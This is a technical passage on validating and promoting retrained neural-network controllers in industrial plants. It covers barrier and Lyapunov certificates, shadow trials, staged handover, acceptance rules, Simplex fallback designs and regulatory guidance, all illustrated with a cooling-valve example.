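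### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function of the plant's state that proves a property of every run without following sets from step to step. For a barrier certificate h, with x′ as the state that follows x, engineers must show that

h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x,
if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0.

A run that starts with h at or above zero can then never reach an unsafe state. For the cooling loop, h(T) = 25 − (T − 40)² is negative exactly when the temperature is outside its safe range. When readings arrive without delay, the candidate reduces any deviation to a quarter of its size, so h never falls, which completes the proof.

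In continuous time, the second condition is that the rate of change of h must not be negative where h is zero, so the plant cannot cross the barrier. Damare and colleagues used polynomials with 41 to 92 terms as certificates for their grid. These prove that the conventional controller is safe. The network has no certificate of its own, and its safety depends on that controller taking over in time.

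A Lyapunov certificate proves that the plant returns to its target. Its function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the cooling loop with prompt readings, V = (T − 40)² works for any slope k between 0 and 8, because each step multiplies V by (1 − 0.25k)². V therefore works for both the old model and the candidate. After retraining, engineers can often start from the old certificate, but they must prove its conditions again because the next state depends on the new network.

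A loop may still be safe if a function fails the conditions. When readings arrive late, the old model still settles at 40, even though V rises between minutes 2 and 3. A certificate for that loop needs a function of the last two temperatures. The proof can be hard even with a suitable function, as it was for most tools on the small drone controller in the 2026 verification competition.

### Bounding the distance from a trusted loop

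Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, bound how far a run can depart from that of a trusted reference loop. The reference is a linear controller with a linear plant model. Subtracting its equations from those of the neural loop leaves equations for the deviation. In these, the difference between the two controllers' outputs has a part that depends on the network's slope, a part that comes from training error, and a bounded remainder. A solver then looks for a function, similar to a Lyapunov certificate, that proves

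‖y − ŷ‖ < γ·√(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²).

Here y and ŷ are the outputs of the neural loop and the reference, d is the command signal, and x̂ is the reference's state. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared signal over the whole run.

γ was 0.040 for a robot arm with a network of 13 hidden neurons, and between 0.099 and 0.199 for the three position coordinates of a Mars lander. In 100 simulated landings, the lander started more than 8 kilometres from its target in one direction and about 4 kilometres in the other, and missed by less than 170 metres in the first direction and less than 460 metres in the second.

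Zenati and Aouf claim more than their published numbers support. They use the total deviation over a run to draw a band around the arm's path at every instant, but the total does not limit the deviation at each moment. An output that is wrong by 5 degrees for a hundredth of a second contributes only √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5. They also prove a theorem about the peak deviation, which is the right tool for a safety limit, but the values they give for the arm and the lander are for the total. One of the two landings they plot is labelled a failure although it stays inside the band, so a run can stay close to the reference and still fail.

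The method also leaves out sampling, rounding and computing delays, and does not cover ReLU networks. In the cooling loop, the delay alone determines whether the candidate settles or fails. The proof assumes a linear reference, so an operator who wants to compare a candidate with an older network would need a different one.

### Shadow operation

Shadow operation tests the candidate on live data while the old model keeps control. The data contain the plant's real noise, gaps, sensor faults and timing, so the trial can uncover a wrong unit, a preprocessing error or a network that runs too slowly. None of these problems can harm the plant during the trial, because the candidate's outputs do not reach it.

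Shadow operation tests the candidate only on states that occur under the old model's control. In the cooling loop with late readings, the old model brings the temperature from 41 to 40 and keeps it there. The two models' openings never differ by more than 3 points, so the candidate would pass a comparison with a tolerance of 4. But if the candidate had been in control from the same start, the temperature would have fallen below 35 after 14 minutes. A longer trial wouldn't help, because the old model prevents the swings from building up.

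*Neural Simplex Architecture* adds simulation to shadow operation. While the simpler controller runs the plant, the software computes the state that the network's proposed action would have produced one step later and uses it to retrain the network. In the pendulum and insulin studies, before returning control to the network, the software simulated the next ten steps under the network's control and checked that it would propose no unrecoverable action. In the cooling loop, a ten-step check from 41°C would miss the fault, which takes 14 steps to appear.

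Operators can get more from a shadow trial by replaying it. From the log, they calculate the disturbance that the plant's equation doesn't explain:

dₜ = Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ − 0.25·(60 − uₜ).

They then simulate the same period with the candidate in control and these disturbances added. The simulation now includes the states that the candidate's own actions would have caused, although the result again depends on the plant model. Errors in the model also become part of dₜ, where they can be mistaken for disturbances.

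### Limited, supervised handover

Testing the real loop requires letting the candidate act on the real plant. Operators can limit the risk by choosing a calm period, having someone watch, and mixing the candidate's output with the operational model's, raising the candidate's share in stages. The mixture behaves as follows for the cooling loop with late readings.

| Candidate's share of the output | Slope, points per degree | Size of the swings |
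|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | halves every 2 minutes |
| 25% | 2.75 | halves every 4 minutes |
| 50% | 3.50 | halves every 10 minutes |
| 75% | 4.25 | doubles every 23 minutes |
| 100% | 5.00 | doubles every 6 minutes |

At a share of 50 percent, the temperature still settles and no limit is broken, but the swings last five times as long as before. A supervisor who measures how quickly the swings die out would stop here instead of going on to the next stage, which checking only for violations would allow. Seeing the swings may require a small, safe change to the target temperature, since the controller has nothing to correct when the plant is steady.

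The operator should also decide in advance when the old model takes back control. If the candidate has full control and the stopping range is 37 to 43°C, the temperature leaves that range in minute 8, when it reaches 36.96°C. The old model then brings it back above 39°C within two minutes. If the stopping range were as wide as the safe range, the old model would take over only after the temperature had become unsafe.

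Each stage tests a different controller, so success at 50 percent does not prove that the handover will succeed at 100 percent. The last stage has to run at full share long enough to include the plant's ordinary disturbances. Even then, a handover in July will not include a cold start, so the operator may want to repeat the supervision during the first cold start.

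## The decision to promote the candidate

An acceptance rule states which checks the candidate must pass before it replaces the operational model, who may make an exception, what to record, and when to restore the old model. Engineers should write the rule before they see any results, because a failed check looks less important once everyone knows how much energy the candidate saves.

### An acceptance rule for the cooling valve

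| Check | Requirement | If the candidate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Proof of every output limit over the whole input domain within 24 hours | Counterexample: reject. No answer: hold until the safety engineer approves other evidence |
| Random inputs | No violation in 3,000 independent draws from a full year's log | Reject |
| Curated inputs | Correct output in all 140 cases | Reject |
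| Simulated runs | Temperature stays between 35 and 45°C in all 300 runs, with realistic delays and disturbances | Reject |
| Comparison with the old model | No regressions in cold starts, and at most 15 in 1,000 logged inputs | Review every regression |
| Average error | Below the old model's 2.02 points | Keep the old model |

The thresholds depend on how much harm a failure could do. Three hundred clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 percent, which would be far too high if a failure could injure someone. A low average error can't make up for breaking a limit, so the promotion rule never combines the results into one score.

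Neither the people who trained the candidate nor a production manager waiting for it should be able to waive a failed check. A safety engineer could waive a curated case because the test is wrong, but not because the failure looks small.

The record should let another engineer repeat the decision. It needs a checksum of the weights installed on the PLC, the training data, the limits and input domain, the random seeds, and the verifier's version and settings. It also needs the results for rejected candidates, and a name and reason for every exception.

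### A candidate with mixed results

Suppose a candidate controller for the cooling valve has no violations in 3,000 random draws. It passes 139 of the 140 curated cases, but in the other, a cold start, its raw output is an opening of 17 percent, below the minimum of 20. The verifier proves that the output never exceeds the maximum of 100 percent, but runs out of time before it can prove or disprove that the valve moves at most 2 percentage points per step, which is the rate limit.

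The random tests justify 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of inputs from the year's log violate the limits tested. Cold starts make up 2 percent of that log, so up to 5 percent of cold-start inputs could violate them within that bound. The failed case therefore doesn't contradict the random tests.

That one case proves the candidate falls below its minimum, whatever the random tests found. Under the rule, the old model stays in service unless the case turns out to be faulty.

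The timeout doesn't show whether the network obeys the rate limit. The engineers could give the verifier more time or look at how far it got. If it had split the input domain into 64 boxes and proved the limit on 61 of them, they could concentrate a directed search on the remaining three. They could also put a rate limiter behind the network, so that the valve never moves more than 2 points per step. This protects the valve but can delay a correction the plant needs, so they would have to repeat the simulated runs with the limiter in place.

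Another option is to promote the candidate for normal running only and leave cold starts to the old model. If the three undecided boxes also lie in cold starts, this deals with both problems. However, the two networks' outputs could differ by more than 2 points at the changeover, which would break the rate limit even if each network stayed within it. The combination is a new controller, so the engineers should apply the whole rule to it instead of treating it as an exception.

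Rejecting a candidate is also risky, because the old model may no longer be adequate. In the gas-separation unit studied by Rebello and colleagues, the old network's settings no longer met the purity specification. The rule should specify what runs the plant if no candidate passes, which could be the old model at full or reduced output, or a simpler controller. It should also count the next candidate as a further attempt, which needs more random tests to keep the overall risk the same.

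### When the old model returns

Some events, such as a raw output outside its limits, should bring the old model back at once. Others should do so only if they happen too often. Suppose a clamp corrected the old model's output about twice a week, at unrelated times. If the rule brings the old model back after seven corrections in one week, a candidate that is no worse will trigger it in about one week in 220. A candidate that needs about six corrections a week will trigger it in 39 percent of weeks, so the operator will usually notice the problem within two or three weeks. A lower threshold would reveal the problem sooner but would also bring the old model back needlessly more often.

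The old model can take over quickly only if it is still installed and receiving live inputs, so it makes sense to keep it in shadow operation for a while after promotion. If the readings are outside both networks' input domains, neither network is safe to use, and the operator needs a different kind of controller.

### The Simplex design

A weekly count is also too slow to stop a dangerous action. The Simplex architecture adds a fallback controller that can take over within one control step. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to upgrade a control system while it runs, and applied it to a process for making semiconductors.

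A decision module checks each action the unproven controller proposes and passes it on only if the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

For the cooling loop with prompt readings, engineers can prove that such a design is safe in a few lines. Let the disturbance change the temperature by at most 1 degree per minute. The module accepts an opening u at temperature T only if

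36 ≤ T + 0.25·(60 − u) ≤ 44.

At 42°C, for example, it accepts openings from 52 to 84 percent. Even with the worst disturbance, the next temperature then lies between 35 and 45. If the network proposes anything else, the fallback sets

u = 60 + 4·(T − 40),

which brings the temperature to within 1 degree of 40 from anywhere in the safe range. So the temperature never leaves that range.

This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note more generally that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. They also caution that the design should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A network that output random numbers would be safe behind the module above, but the fallback would be in control much of the time.

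If the decision module is proven, the engineers can drop the requirement that the network itself be safe in the closed loop. They still have to show that the candidate performs well, computes its output in time and seldom triggers the fallback. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting delays, false alarms, safety margins and how often recovery succeeds, and notes that frequent unnecessary stops don't resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

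Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replacing the advance proof of the fallback with checks at run time. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally output unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. In principle, an old neural model could then serve as the fallback without its own proof, provided the run-time checks were sound.

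The rule for handing control back also matters. In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) let a small racing car leave its normal mode as soon as one reading shows an obstacle too close. The car returns only after six consecutive clear readings, which keeps sensor noise from switching it back too early.

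### What the proof requires of the decision module

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft with theory but no experiments, work out when a safety guarantee survives any replacement of the network. The module must compute a whole set of safe actions, as the inequality above does, and the network must have no other route to the actuator. The probability of a violation during a run is then at most

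Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the plant's true state ever lies outside the module's range of possible states. εₜ is the chance of an error in computing the safe set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback and the plant model. If the computation is deterministic and correct, every εₜ is zero.

Testing only the proposed action is weaker for the same reason that testing one candidate after another is: each retry gives a dangerous option another chance to pass. If a test wrongly passes 5 percent of dangerous actions, the chance that it passes at least one in 10 independent attempts is about 40 percent. This problem affects controllers that sample several actions and retry, but not a plain neural controller, which proposes one action per step.

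The sensors set another limit. Take an action that is safe in one state of the plant and dangerous in another. Let α be the largest permitted chance that the module accepts something dangerous in the second state, and β the largest permitted chance that it blocks the action in the first. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Wan and colleagues prove that

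α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the readings are identical and α is 1 percent, the module must block the safe action at least 99 percent of the time. This could happen in a gas-separation unit whose sensor readings did not depend on the feed composition, since some settings suit one feed but not another. The operator would have to add a sensor or use only settings that suit both feeds.

### How a fallback fails

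A plant can still be within its limits when no controller can keep it there. *Neural Simplex Architecture* gives the example of a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 2 metres at 2 metres per second and 1 metre per second squared. If it is 1.9 metres from a wall at that speed, it has not yet collided, but no controller with the same brakes can stop it in time. A rule that waits for the plant to reach its limit therefore acts too late in any plant with inertia.

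If the rover takes half a second to detect the danger and start braking, it travels another metre first, so it has to switch at 3 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this delay, by shrinking the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one time step. That margin is too small if the actual delay is longer than a step. Some published guarantees leave out the delay. For example, the safety theorem in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) assumes that the fallback starts instantly. A separate offline check has to establish whether the fallback works from every state in which it may take over.

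In the cooling loop, a late reading can cause the module to accept a setting it should reject. Suppose the latest reading, 41°C, is a minute old and the temperature has since risen to 44°C. The network proposes 48 percent, which warms the equipment by 3 degrees. The module computes 41 + 3 = 44 and accepts, but the temperature reaches 47°C. To prevent this, the module has to estimate the current temperature from its own last action and allow for two minutes of disturbances instead of one.

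The inequality in the module's switching rule uses a plant response of 0.25 degrees per percentage point. If a new pump raises this to 0.4, the module still accepts an opening of 44 percent at 40°C because it calculates a resulting temperature of 44°C, but the temperature rises to 46.4°C. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a plant so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. This weakness is a problem for a retrained controller because a changed plant is one of the main reasons to retrain. Engineers can reuse the proof for a new network, but they have to check the plant model again whenever the plant changes.

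### What authorities ask of plant operators

The most direct official guidance on AI in plant control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. "Operational technology" means the computers that control physical equipment.

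The agencies want operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware. They say the AI system should enter production for further tests only after "sufficient testing in a non-production environment". They don't specify a method, number of tests or failure rate that would count as sufficient. Random draws, curated cases or a proof could all qualify, but so could much weaker testing.

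The guidance is more concrete about what happens after promotion. It recommends that operators set safe operating bounds, log inputs and outputs, and choose thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, though it again leaves the threshold values to them. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. One listed risk is that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, so operators who count on manual control as a last resort should practise it.

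In March 2021, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published the second edition of Japan's guidelines for petroleum and chemical plants. Under the guidelines, developers choose one of four levels for avoiding risk and one of three for performance. These choices determine which of three levels of internal quality the data, model and operation must reach. The guidelines cover five uses, including the optimisation of plant operation, and provide a template for recording the assessment. They also quote a plant owner who would leave only non-critical facilities to AI because it had not been sufficiently assessed.

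The gap in IEC 61511 concerns safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that shut down a plant in an emergency. A neural controller can still run a process that a conventional safety system protects. According to Fink and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, and ISO/PAS 8800 both recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. The first is a technical report, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, and the second was written for road vehicles, not plants.

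### Models that change after approval

Other sectors have had to decide whether a changed model needs a new approval. Since December 2022, US law has let medical device makers agree on future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A manufacturer that follows the plan can then release a retrained model without a new application. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria and the FDA reviews them, so the thresholds differ from device to device.

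The EU AI Act has a similar rule. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For a network retrained offline, the general definition matters more, which covers unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it will cover only some plant controllers. The Act requires tests against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds but doesn't set the thresholds.

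Aviation specialists use the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that shows a trained model meets its requirements. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, to inform the US regulator. They describe the same cycle as in a plant, in which one fixed network replaces another after offline retraining. They want evidence about the model during training, the finished model and the version converted to run on the aircraft. They say they haven't considered how much evidence would be sufficient.

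A plant operator could borrow the medical approach by agreeing the acceptance rule with the regulator or insurer once, then applying it to each candidate. The agreement would have to limit what may change between candidates. The rule could apply to new weights in the same architecture, while a new sensor, a wider input domain or a different plant would require renegotiating the agreement.

### Whether sampling and a fallback are enough

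Supporters of run-time protection argue that proving a complex controller safe in advance is often impossible and always slow. Bak (2009) writes in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* that formally verifying all control software is often impractical. Hobbs and colleagues add that operators want to update software quickly without repeating a costly verification each time. They open with the example of an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not rely on any proof that the pilot would fly safely. On this view, a learned controller may propose any action as long as its authority over the plant stays conditional, as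 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts it.

Those who want proof point to how neural networks fail. Fink and colleagues stress that small changes in the input can lead to unexpected outputs, and that critical control systems need hard or probabilistic guarantees. Testing a sample of inputs may miss the ones that cause such outputs. They also concede that most tools for the closed loop don't scale to networks with many parameters, and that certificates for large networks are still a research problem.

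A conventional Simplex design needs a proof for the fallback and the switching rule, so its supporters would also reject random tests combined with an unverified fallback. The dispute is about whether the network needs a proof as well, and the answer depends on the plant. If the plant can quickly reach a safe state from anywhere it normally operates, and engineers know its response well, a proven fallback gives stronger protection than any number of random tests of the network. If shutdown is slow or dangerous, evidence about the network matters much more, because there may be no safe action left by the time the fallback takes over.

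Computing time is a weak reason to skip the proof for a small controller. On CERN's cooling-tower network, a specialised verifier settled several output properties in under a second each, though proving the behaviour of the whole loop is much harder. For a high-consequence plant with a small network, it is reasonable to require proof of the output limits and a proven fallback, and to use sampling to check performance and look for faults that nobody wrote a limit for.
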